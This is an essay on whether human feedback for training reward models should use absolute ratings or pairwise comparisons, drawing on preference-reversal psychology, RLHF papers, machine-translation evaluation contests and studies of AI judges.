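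In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. When different groups each saw only one, they were willing to pay an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger.

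The difference between $24 and $20 could be chance, but the reversal as a whole was highly significant. Hsee attributes the reversal to some features being hard to judge alone. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) says most people have no idea how many words a good dictionary has, so they give the number little weight. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Placing the dictionaries together makes the number of entries meaningful.

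Hsee then used this idea to predict a reversal. He asked another 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who had to use a programming language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than the number of programs. As predicted, the candidate with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one candidate, but the more experienced candidate got higher offers when students saw both. This time the difference was clear when students judged the candidates separately and weaker when they judged them together. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many such reversals and explained them in the same way.

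Everyone in these experiments named a price or a salary, and their answers changed when they saw two options instead of one. The experiments therefore don't compare rating with choosing. A labeller who scores two chatbot answers side by side may favour the same answer as a labeller who picks a winner, and both may disagree with someone who sees each answer alone.

The way people express a preference can change it, even when they see both options. Suppose a buyer cares most about safety, and a safer car costs £30,000. In a matching task, she sets the price at which a less safe car would be equally attractive, say £24,000. If the less safe car costs £22,000, her answer implies that she should prefer it. But in 1988 Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found that people often choose the option that is better on the most important feature, even when their matching answers favour the other. They called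 this the prominence effect.

Ratings show the same effect, but less strongly. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured the option with the better main feature most often when they chose between options and less often when they matched or priced them. Ratings fell in between. People also gave the main feature extra weight when they stated how strongly they preferred one option, so asking labellers how much better an answer is may not remove the effect. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the main feature gets more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. A pairwise label always requires the labeller to tell two answers apart.

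### Which answer should count

Judging things separately can lead to mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people judging dinnerware sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so a buyer could throw away the broken ones and still have more. People preferred the larger set when they saw the two together, and few would defend the opposite preference after noticing the overlap.

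Hsee describes another experiment in which it is harder to say whether separate or joint judgment was better. People considered two ways to resolve a dispute with a neighbour. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. Most people rated the equal split higher when they judged each offer alone, but preferred the unequal split when they saw both. Comparing the offers may have helped them see that taking the equal split would mean giving up $100 out of envy. It may also have drawn their attention to the money and away from fairness, which they would still care about afterwards.

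Comparison can also exaggerate small differences. A shopper comparing two televisions side by side may pay extra for a slight difference in sharpness that she would never notice at home. Her choice correctly identifies the sharper picture, but it is a poor guide to how much she will enjoy the television.

Many psychologists conclude from such reversals that people often have no fixed preference beforehand and form one as they answer. If so, neither format reveals a true preference in every case, and a researcher has to consider how the answer will be used. Comparison suits someone choosing between two dictionaries, but a researcher who wants to predict how satisfied buyers will be also needs to know how they react to the one they take home.

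Both considerations apply to chatbots. A person who reads one answer may not realise that it omits an important warning, just as a student can't tell that 10,000 entries is few. Seeing a more complete answer beside it would help her notice. But users usually see only one answer, and they may not care about a small difference in style that decides a close comparison. To find out how users will react to an answer, a developer would need to have people judge it alone.

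## Why reward modeling adopted pairwise labels

Before 2017, researchers who trained AI systems on human judgments used both scores and preferences. Most of them worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the rule for awarding it. Such a rule is hard to write for a task like cleaning a table, so the researchers asked people to judge what the agent did.

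### Scores and preferences before 2017

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, uses a simple form of absolute rating. A person watches the agent and marks its actions as good, neutral or bad. The system learns to predict these marks, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted mark. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that judging takes much less effort than demonstrating the task, and that the trainer only has to recognise good behaviour. In a later version with a deep neural network, the agent outperformed its trainers at the task. These reasons for asking for judgments instead of demonstrations apply equally to comparisons.

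Other researchers collected scores for longer stretches of behaviour. Daniel and colleagues had people rate a robot's attempts at a task, and El Asri and colleagues worked out a reward function from scores for whole sequences of actions. Unlike a simple preference, such scores record how much better one attempt is than another.

Scores also depend on the trainer's standards, which can change as the agent improves. In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues built a system, COACH, on the assumption that people judge an action relative to what the agent usually does. A trainer may praise an action when the agent is a beginner but not once the agent does it routinely. In their simulations, whether an agent's learning converged depended critically on whether its trainer gave the kind of feedback the system was designed for.

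Researchers could also allow for trainers who contradict themselves. In a system called Advise, the trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the system assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

P = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

If C is 0.8 and there are two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, P is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The system could therefore use inconsistent absolute judgments, as long as it had a model of the inconsistency.

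Some researchers preferred comparisons, such as Akrour and colleagues, who asked people to compare whole runs of a task, and Wilson and colleagues, who used comparisons of short stretches. Fürnkranz and colleagues and Wirth and colleagues also learned from preferences. Zhang and colleagues give the usual reason for using comparisons. When a simulated robot has many joints, a person can hardly tell whether one small movement is good, so it is more natural to ask which of two behaviours she prefers. But this argument combines two changes, from single movements to stretches of behaviour and from scores to comparisons. A person may well find a stretch easier to judge, but she could still give it a score.

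Some experiments with preferences involved no human judgments. According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson's group generated its "human" answers from the same statistical model that its method assumed. Such an experiment can show that the method works if people behave like the model, but it can't show that people behave that way.

### The choice in 2017

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train much larger systems with feedback from people who weren't experts. They gave contractors a short description of each task, then asked them to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of one- or two-second clips. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. Training used 700 comparisons per task for the simulated robots and 5,500 for the Atari video games, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

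In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano et al. asked for comparisons mainly because they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially for the robotics tasks and new behaviours such as a backflip. Their introduction is more cautious, describing comparisons as easier "in some domains" and equally useful for learning.

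They report no measurement to support this. They don't say how many people tried to give scores, what scale those people used or how often they contradicted themselves. They cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, Luce's book on choice, a 1957 paper by Shepard and Elo's book on rating chess players. These works helped them turn choices into scores, but they cite no study that compares the reliability of pairwise choices and direct scores. Shah and colleagues had published their Mechanical Turk experiments three years earlier, and exam researchers had been working on the question for much longer.

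The observation may still have been right. A contractor who has just seen a simulated one-legged robot for the first time doesn't know what performance deserves a 6 out of 10. In that respect, scoring the robot is more like estimating the pitch of a piano note than like marking an essay after marking hundreds of others. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, scoring added a lot of error to the pitch estimates.

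Christiano and colleagues did test different clip lengths. Longer clips taught the system more per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time grew in proportion to length. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had used whole runs, with less than ten times the human time. They didn't report a similar test with real people of whether scores or comparisons worked better.

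"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared human contractors with an oracle, a program that knew the true reward and always picked the better clip. On the robotics tasks, people's answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better, apparently because their instructions told them to favour a robot that was standing upright. On most of the Atari games, people's answers worked as well as the oracle's or slightly worse. People's comparisons were evidently good enough to train these agents, but nobody knows how well absolute ratings from the same people would have worked.

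### Scores from an oracle that makes no mistakes

The 2017 paper includes one test of scores, which used the oracle instead of people. The test was an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see how much that part matters. The oracle reported each clip's true total reward instead of picking a winner, and the network learned to predict that total by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. On the Atari games, the two formats gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better.

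Christiano and colleagues think scores did badly on robotics because the size of the rewards varied so much. Suppose most clips have a total reward of 1 or 2, but a few have a total of 100. If the network predicts 90 for one of the large totals, the squared error is 100. If it predicts 1.5 for both a 1 and a 2, it fails to distinguish them, but the two squared errors add up to only 0.5. Training will then mostly reduce errors on the large totals and do little to correct errors on the small differences that separate most clips.

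Comparisons avoid this problem. Once the network confidently predicts that a clip worth 100 beats a clip worth 1, the loss on that pair is almost zero. If it can't tell which of two clips is better, the loss is 0.69, whether the clips are worth 1 and 2 or 1 and 100. In the Atari games, the researchers had already limited the size of the rewards, so the network mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. That removed the main difficulty with scores, so comparisons no longer had an advantage.

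The oracle never made a mistake, so this experiment can't test whether people are more reliable when they compare. In the earlier noise calculation's terms, scoring added no error, and ρ was zero. The oracle calculated each comparison from the two true totals, so the comparisons contained no information that the scores lacked. The comparisons did better on robotics because they were easier for the network to fit.

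A developer who has collected scores can get the same benefit by rescaling them or by turning them into comparisons before training, as the oracle did. If people had scored the clips from 1 to 10, no clip could have received 100. The ablation is therefore good evidence for training a network on differences between scores, but not evidence about whether to ask people for scores or comparisons. To test the main motive, the researchers would have needed contractors to score and compare the same clips, preferably more than once.

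Simulations still have this limitation. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated both comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. To imitate human error, they added noise to the underlying rewards and derived both kinds of answer from these noisy rewards. This treats the formats consistently, but it leaves out the possibility that people make larger errors in one format than in the other.

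### Were the labellers more consistent?

From 2019 on, developers applied the method to language models. They gave four kinds of reasons for using comparisons: people make them more consistently than ratings, the labels are quicker or cheaper to collect, a network can fit them more easily, and they suit existing data and methods.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of labellers' consistency. The researchers trained a language model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four texts. When the researchers asked people for a number in early experiments, they found it "hard for humans to provide consistent fine-grained quantitative distinctions". The paper gives no figures for this either, but an appendix describes what went wrong when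 an earlier version of the project used ratings from 1 to 10.

Careless labellers are easier to catch when they compare texts than when they rate them, whether or not comparing makes honest labellers more accurate. The labelling company mixed in test questions on which trusted labellers had already agreed, and dropped people who did badly on them. But ratings sometimes bunched at a few values, such as 7 and 8. Suppose trusted labellers give 45% of the texts a 7 and 45% an 8. Someone who enters 7 every time without reading is exactly right 45% of the time and within one point at least 90% of the time. By contrast, someone who guesses which of four texts is best is right only 25% of the time.

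Ratings also drifted during training. As the language model changed, labellers adjusted to the new texts, so a 7 late in the project didn't mean the same as a 7 at the start. The laboratory research on tones would predict this, although Ziegler and colleagues don't cite it. The drift matters for reward models because developers often collect labels in rounds. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta, explains that a reward model's accuracy can quickly get worse unless developers train it on answers from the latest version of the language model. If labellers' standards rise with each version, an improved answer may get the same score as its predecessor, but a comparison between two answers from the same round isn't affected.

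Comparisons can drift too if labellers change their minds about what makes an answer good. To check for this, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had labellers compare summaries from a fixed model with summaries written by people in most batches. The rate at which labellers preferred the model's summaries stayed fairly constant. Developers could check ratings similarly by putting some old answers into every new batch, and then correct for any change.

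Stiennon and colleagues say in a footnote that recent work supports collecting comparisons "rather than Likert scores" (ratings on a short numbered scale). The only work they cite is *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019). Li, Weston and Roller wrote that paper because they wanted a better way to compare the quality of two chatbots, and they weren't collecting labels to train a reward model.

In Li and colleagues' method, a person reads two whole conversations side by side and chooses, for example, the more engaging speaker. The researchers compared the results with ratings that earlier papers had published for the same chatbots. The two formats mostly agreed about which chatbot was better. The table shows how many statistically significant differences each format found in conversations between chatbots and people, with human speakers counted as one of the systems.

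| Quality judged | Pairs of systems with known ratings | Significant with comparisons | Significant with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging (conversations about a Wikipedia topic) | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Interesting (small talk) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-sounding (small talk) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Engaging (small talk) | 9 | 3 | 5 |

In total, comparisons found 17 significant differences out of 25, and ratings found 15. Comparisons also separated all nine pairs in the last row, where each chatbot talked to itself, but there were no ratings of such conversations to compare. For one closely matched pair, comparisons found a significant difference in fewer hours of work than ratings, which found none.

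This is weak support for pairwise labels. The ratings came from other papers and from people who had just taken part in the conversation, while the comparisons came from people who read it afterwards. Li and colleagues also tried several wordings of each comparison question and kept those that produced the most agreement, whereas the rating questions were not tested this way. For the question about which speaker was more interesting, agreement ranged from 70% to 87% depending on the wording, though only about 20 people answered each version. A method that ranks chatbots well by averaging many judgments also may not be the best source of individual labels for a reward model.

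The agreement figures from the language-model projects show how much consistency varied even among developers using comparisons. Guessing is right more often with two options than with four, so the last column gives the share of the possible improvement over guessing.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement | Guessing | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers and labellers | 38% | 25% | 17% |
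| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researchers and labellers | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 72% | 50% | 44% |

Both projects used Reddit posts, but the summaries came from different models. Stiennon and colleagues responded to the earlier trouble by training labellers, answering their questions in a chat room and giving them regular feedback. They also reduced the number of options from four to two, but the closer supervision seems more likely to have caused most of the improvement. Neither project reports how well labellers agreed when they gave scores, so we can't tell whether changing the format would have mattered as much.

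Comparison also didn't stop labellers from taking shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues found that their model had learned to copy whole sentences from the original text. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying, which is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. They suggest that asking people what is wrong with a summary might work better than having them rate or compare summaries.

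### More labels for the same reading

A labeller who compares two answers has to read the prompt as well as both answers. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four texts at a time so that they could read the prompt once for all four. For *InstructGPT*, the model that came before ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that this was done "in order to speed up comparison collection". OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers gave 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36.

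The pairs from one ranking aren't independent evidence, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A has to rank above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent choices. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

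The table below shows what a labeller could produce in different formats by reading 36 answers. It leaves out the time needed to read prompts and decide.

| Task | Prompts covered | Pairs | Most information possible, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer from 1 to 7 | 36 | none directly | 101 |
| Choose the better of two | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Choose the best of four | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| Rank nine | 4 | 144 | 74 |

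Ranking many answers yields more pairs for the same amount of reading than comparing two at a time. But scores could carry even more information, so saving on reading isn't a reason to prefer rankings to scores. The experiments with tones showed that people convey far less information than the theoretical maximum when they score, and the maximum for rankings is equally unrealistic. Which format gives more useful information for the same amount of reading therefore depends on how many errors people make in each, which is again a question of consistency.

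*InstructGPT*'s labellers both rated and ranked answers, so ranking didn't save them the time that rating takes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose the values they train into language models, reports that labellers first gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered several yes-or-no questions about it. They then ranked the answers, and their instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. The developers trained the reward model on the rankings, even though they had the scores.

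*Llama 2* gives a different reason for Meta's choice of simple pairs, mainly that they allowed a greater diversity of prompts. The table shows that pairs cover more than four times as many prompts as rankings of nine, but scores could cover twice as many as pairs, so prompt diversity is a reason to prefer pairs to long rankings but not to scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes another way Anthropic saved effort. People chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn, and they continued the conversation with the answer they chose. Choosing took little extra work because they had to read the answers anyway, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. If people had only scored the answers, a tie would have left it unclear which one to continue with. Anthropic wanted tasks to be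 "as intuitive and familiar as possible", but it gave this as a reason for using conversation, not for preferring comparisons to ratings.

Cost also affected how many people judged each pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per pair so that they could label as many pairs as possible. *InstructGPT*'s developers likewise had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. Labels had been fairly cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Reading long answers and training labellers to judge them made labels much more expensive. The summarisation project took thousands of labeller hours.

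### Easier to fit

Raw scores from several people are awkward to train on. Ziegler and colleagues report that two good labellers often ranked texts similarly but gave them different scores, so the researchers had to adjust the ratings before training. Comparisons make this adjustment unnecessary, although a statistical model like Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's can also adjust the ratings.

The same project tested both formats on artificial tasks and found that comparisons were "almost as useful" as absolute numbers. This suggests that numbers had a slight advantage when human error played no part, which agrees with the theory, since a comparison discards the size of the gap. The ease of fitting evidently depends on the task, though. Comparisons did much better in the robotics ablation, presumably because the scores there varied so much in size.

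Scores learned from pairwise labels also need adjusting, because they have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that summaries written by people averaged zero, and *InstructGPT*'s developers did the same with answers written by their labellers. The calculation is simple, but developers have to adjust the scale whether they use pairwise labels or absolute ratings.

Several developers collected more detail than the standard loss can use. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers report on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but trained the reward model only to predict the winner. Anthropic's labellers could also say how strongly they preferred an answer, but the developers discarded pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. Both groups of labellers were giving a kind of rating, but of the difference between two answers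 rather than of each answer separately.

Meta did use the extra detail. *Decoding Alignment* describes how labellers chose among four degrees of preference, which the developers built into the loss as a margin. The loss subtracts this margin from the predicted gap between the two answers' scores, so a stronger preference requires a larger gap to reach the same loss. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher and the margin is also 1, the loss is 0.69, the same as for equal scores with no margin. A small change to the method therefore let the model learn from how strongly labellers preferred an answer, as well as which one they preferred.

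### Following earlier work

Each project also had a working example to copy. Ziegler and colleagues say they followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose. Stiennon and colleagues followed Ziegler's project, and InstructGPT's developers followed both. Several researchers worked on more than one of these projects, so the later papers aren't independent evidence that comparisons are better. By 2022 the developers no longer needed to argue for the format. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* even warns that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way" to guide a model. It suggests having labellers edit answers or write criticisms of them instead, but doesn't mention training on ratings.

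The statistical methods were older still. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to research on ranking search results, a field called learning to rank. Search engines can learn from clicks. A click doesn't come with a score, but it can suggest that the user preferred that result to others on the page. Methods that learn from preferences therefore suit click data, regardless of how reliable deliberate ratings are.

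Comparisons also suited the way developers measured progress. Anthropic had people choose between answers from different models and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Elo uses the same formula as the reward model but a different unit. A one-point difference on the reward model's scale equals a difference of about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 73% of the time. Developers could therefore describe a model's progress and a reward model's predictions on one scale. They could also combine comparisons with ratings. Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons, then had labellers rate the finished summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality.

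Absolute ratings were a practical alternative at the time. According to Anthropic's paper, the developers of Google's LaMDA, a conversational model from the same period, collected absolute ratings and trained the model without reinforcement learning. The two projects differed in too many ways for their results to show which format was better. Three years later, Metz and colleagues still wrote that developers "assumed" people find comparisons easier, and cited a 2017 survey of preference-based learning in support.

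## Tests of ratings against comparisons on AI output

Machine translation researchers used both formats on AI output long before chatbots. Unlike the builders of reward models, they moved from comparisons to direct scores. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual contest, made this change to its official method in 2017, the year Christiano and colleagues published their case for comparisons.

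### Why translation researchers stopped ranking

*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee et al., 2016) describes the old procedure. A judge saw a source sentence, a human translation of it and the output of up to five systems, and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. The organisers split each ranking into pairs and fitted scores with TrueSkill, a method designed for rating players of online games. The 2016 contest produced about 569,000 pairwise results.

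Ranking clearly didn't make the judges consistent, although some of the competing systems were very similar, which makes any judgment harder. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between different judges on the same pair averaged 0.36. When a judge saw the same pair again, agreement with their own earlier verdict averaged 0.53.

The organisers also worried that a system's result depended on which outputs appeared beside it. In earlier contests, systems had gained or lost unfairly because judges saw them more often next to poor translations or good ones. TrueSkill allows for the strength of each opponent, which should remove part of this unfairness, but a bad translation can still make the one beside it look better.

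In 2016 the organisers therefore tried direct assessment alongside the official ranking. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw one system's output with a human translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well the output expressed the same meaning. Workers didn't need to know the source language, so the organisers could recruit many more people.

According to *Direct Assessment* (2016), a presentation at the conference, ranking translations took about 8 hours of work per system, and scoring them by direct assessment would take about 2.5. Most of the saving came from assuming that 500 scores per system might be enough, whereas the ranking covered about 1,500 outputs per system. Judges spent about 21 seconds on each output they ranked, and the estimate for scoring works out at 18 seconds. The trial collected more than 5,000 scores per system on average, and the organisers discarded about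 half.

The organisers threw out those scores because many workers had been careless. To detect this, they had hidden spoiled copies of some translations, with a run of words replaced by a random phrase, and they kept only workers who scored the spoiled copies significantly lower than the originals. Of 1,307 workers who judged meaning, 735 passed. Nearly all of those who passed also gave similar scores when they saw the same translation twice. Ziegler and colleagues later found it hard to catch careless raters by checking ratings against agreed answers. Spoiled copies avoid that difficulty because no one has to agree on a correct score.

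The organisers then standardised the remaining workers' scores the way Benton and Gallacher scaled examiners' marks. Suppose Price's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and Quinn's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An 80 from Price and a 70 from Quinn both become 1, because each is one standard deviation above that worker's average. The method doesn't require several people to score the same translations, provided each worker gets a similar mix of good and bad ones. Workers scored translations in sets of 100, so that assumption is reasonable. If a labeller scored only a few answers, their average would be much less reliable.

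Across seven language pairs, the correlation between the standardised scores and the official ranking ranged from 0.92 to 0.997. Each correlation covers only 6 to 12 systems, and in some contests one very poor system raised it. The correlations are also based on averages over hundreds or thousands of judgments per system. They show that either format can be used to identify the better system, but not which format gives the better label for a single translation, the kind of label reward models learn from.

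Another reason not to apply this result directly to chatbots is that workers scored each translation with a human translation beside it, so they didn't have to keep the whole standard in their heads. Their scores were absolute only in the sense that they didn't see other systems' outputs. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply to a request for advice or a poem usually has no reference answer to consult.

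Direct assessment didn't remain the preferred method either. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, describe it as simple and fast but less reliable than Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a slow method that needs specialists to mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between MQM raters of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, significantly better than for direct assessment.

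Kocmi and colleagues proposed a compromise in which raters mark each error and its severity, without classifying it in detail, and then give the translation an overall score. In a test on 12 systems and one human translator, this method was as accurate as MQM, but faster and cheaper. By 2025 it was the standard method. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the contest used it for every language pair that people evaluated except two, which were evaluated with MQM.

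Translation researchers thus improved absolute ratings by having judges look for faults before giving a number. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly proposed asking people what was wrong with summaries. The choice of format isn't settled, however. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) lists comparative judgment among recent attempts to improve MQM itself.

### Rating and comparing the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, studied the labels that developers use for training, whereas the translation contests tested ways of evaluating finished systems. They used 500 pairs of short answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers individually from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the answers in each pair, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item in each format, and the main analysis combined the judgments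 of three.

The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which answer was rated higher. They did the same with judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the AI model behind ChatGPT at the time, on about 42,000 pairs.

| Ratings against direct comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Only the ratings were equal | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Only the comparison was equal | 17.5% | 19.4% |
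| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons conflict in about 60% of cases. In most of these conflicts, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Tied ratings are common on a seven-point scale, especially when most answers get high marks, and about 80% of these answers scored above 4. A tie in the ratings is compatible with a narrow win in the comparison. Opposite winners are a more serious conflict. Among the pairs for which both formats produced a winner, people's ratings and comparisons favored different answers in about a third, compared with the half expected by chance.

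Judging whether the format caused these conflicts requires knowing how often people disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons, giving full credit for matching verdicts and half credit when only one was a tie. One worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Scoring the table the same way gives 63% agreement between people's ratings and their comparisons. Random verdicts with the same share of ties would give about 56%.

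So people who rated agreed with people who compared about as often as people who compared agreed with each other, and both rates were only slightly better than chance. The format may still have added some conflict, because verdicts that combine three people should agree with each other more often than one person agrees with a group. But most of the 60% looks like ordinary disagreement about answers of similar quality. The researchers found that conflicts were more common when the two ratings were close, which fits this explanation.

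Bansal and colleagues favour another explanation, that people attend to different qualities when rating than when comparing. Their evidence is a handful of reasons that workers gave for their judgments, and these conflict. In their summary, people rated dense answers higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing, but in one of their examples, workers who compared preferred the dense answer and those who rated marked it down.

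In a further test, judges saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. This separates the form of the judgment from what the judge sees, which Shah and colleagues' experiments on Mechanical Turk did not do. The order of these scores conflicted with that of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as the direct comparisons had. Both sets of judgments were scores, so choosing a winner instead of giving a number can't explain these conflicts. Either seeing the answers together changed people's opinions, as it did for Hsee's music dictionaries, or the judgments were so noisy that any two sets would have conflicted this often. Comparing the side-by-side scores with the direct comparisons would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the researchers don't report that.

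### What a winner leaves out

A pairwise label doesn't record how much better one answer is, or whether either is good enough. In the biomedical part of the 2016 translation contest, for example, judges chose between "A is better", "B is better" and "equal". They used "equal" both for two correct translations and for two bad ones, and Bojar and colleagues note that the software couldn't distinguish the two cases. A label of "A is better" is also ambiguous, because A may be excellent or just less wrong than B.

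Bansal and colleagues removed ties before training their reward models because the standard loss needs a winner. This discarded nearly half of the comparisons labeled by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A tie indicates that two answers deserve similar scores, and the 2017 project had kept that information.

Labellers can record the size of the difference by choosing among several degrees of preference. Meta built those degrees into the loss as a margin. Another way is to multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, d:

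loss with a weight = −d × log[1 / (1 + e^−gap)]

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, and a weight of 3 raises it to 0.94. One strong preference then counts as much as three slight ones, which matters most when labels conflict. With either a margin or a weight, the developer has to assign a number to "much better", and labellers may differ in how readily they use the phrase. Differences in rater severity and scale use can therefore reappear when labellers rate how much better one answer is than another.

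Neither kind of loss shows whether an answer is acceptable. To find that out, someone has to judge the answer individually or compare it with a reference answer of known quality. In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA released HelpSteer2-Preference, which took pairs of answers that people had already rated individually and added judgments of which was better and by how much. Developers could then train reward models on either kind of label using the same answers, which earlier public datasets hadn't allowed.

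The NVIDIA researchers got their best reward model by training it first on the ratings and then on the preferences, weighted by strength. They tested it mainly on whether it scored the better of two answers higher. The success of training on both suggests that the formats complement each other, as the simulations of mixed budgets did, but the improvement could also come from the extra data in a second set of labels for the same answers.

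### AI judges

Many developers now have AI models do some of the judging, and the psychological arguments for comparison don't automatically apply to these models. An AI model can have faults of its own, but it doesn't get tired, and a developer can clear its memory between answers so that one doesn't influence the next.

One of them affects only comparisons. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo twice which of two answers was better, reversing their order the second time. The instructions required it to pick one. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie, which accounts for the 47% of its comparisons labelled "equal". The order of the answers therefore decided the winner in nearly half the pairs, though many of those answers were probably close in quality, and newer models may be more consistent. A score for a single answer can't have this fault, although it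 can have others. Asking in both orders reveals the problem but doubles the number of questions.

In other tests, AI comparisons have done better than AI scores. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judge videos of robots at work. It scored each robot's progress from 1 to 5 and compared videos of the same task. It also scored and compared answers to questions about the videos. In about 20% of the training pairs, the scores and the comparison ranked the two items in opposite orders.

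Wang and colleagues resolved these conflicts by trusting the comparisons and changing the scores as little as possible. Suppose four videos score 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as the second, fourth, first and third. In that order the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. The scores no longer conflict with the comparisons, although the fourth and first videos are now tied.

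They prove that this averaging, before rounding, never moves the scores further from the true ones overall. The proof assumes that the comparisons give the true order, which is the point in dispute. They also checked AI judgments against human ones on 1,000 test items. Their reward model's comparisons correlated with the human judgments at 0.55 and its scores at 0.42, and the other models they tested showed the same pattern. The gap supports comparisons, but the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, because each comparison is between two videos of the same task, while a correlation between scores also depends on whether the judge is equally strict across tasks.

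The correction mainly made the trained reward model more consistent with itself. Its scores and comparisons agreed on 72% of test pairs, up from 65% for the same model trained on the uncorrected labels. Its accuracy improved much less, from 81.0% to 81.4% on comparisons and from 73.2 to 74.5 out of 100 on scores, and part of this gain came from an extra stage of training.

Another study suggests that the better format depends on what the judge is assessing. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) examined how AI models answer people who ask for advice. They described each reply's approach, which they call its persona, on two scales: how comforting or challenging it is, and how far it helps the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. Two AI models, Gemma and Qwen, judged the replies.

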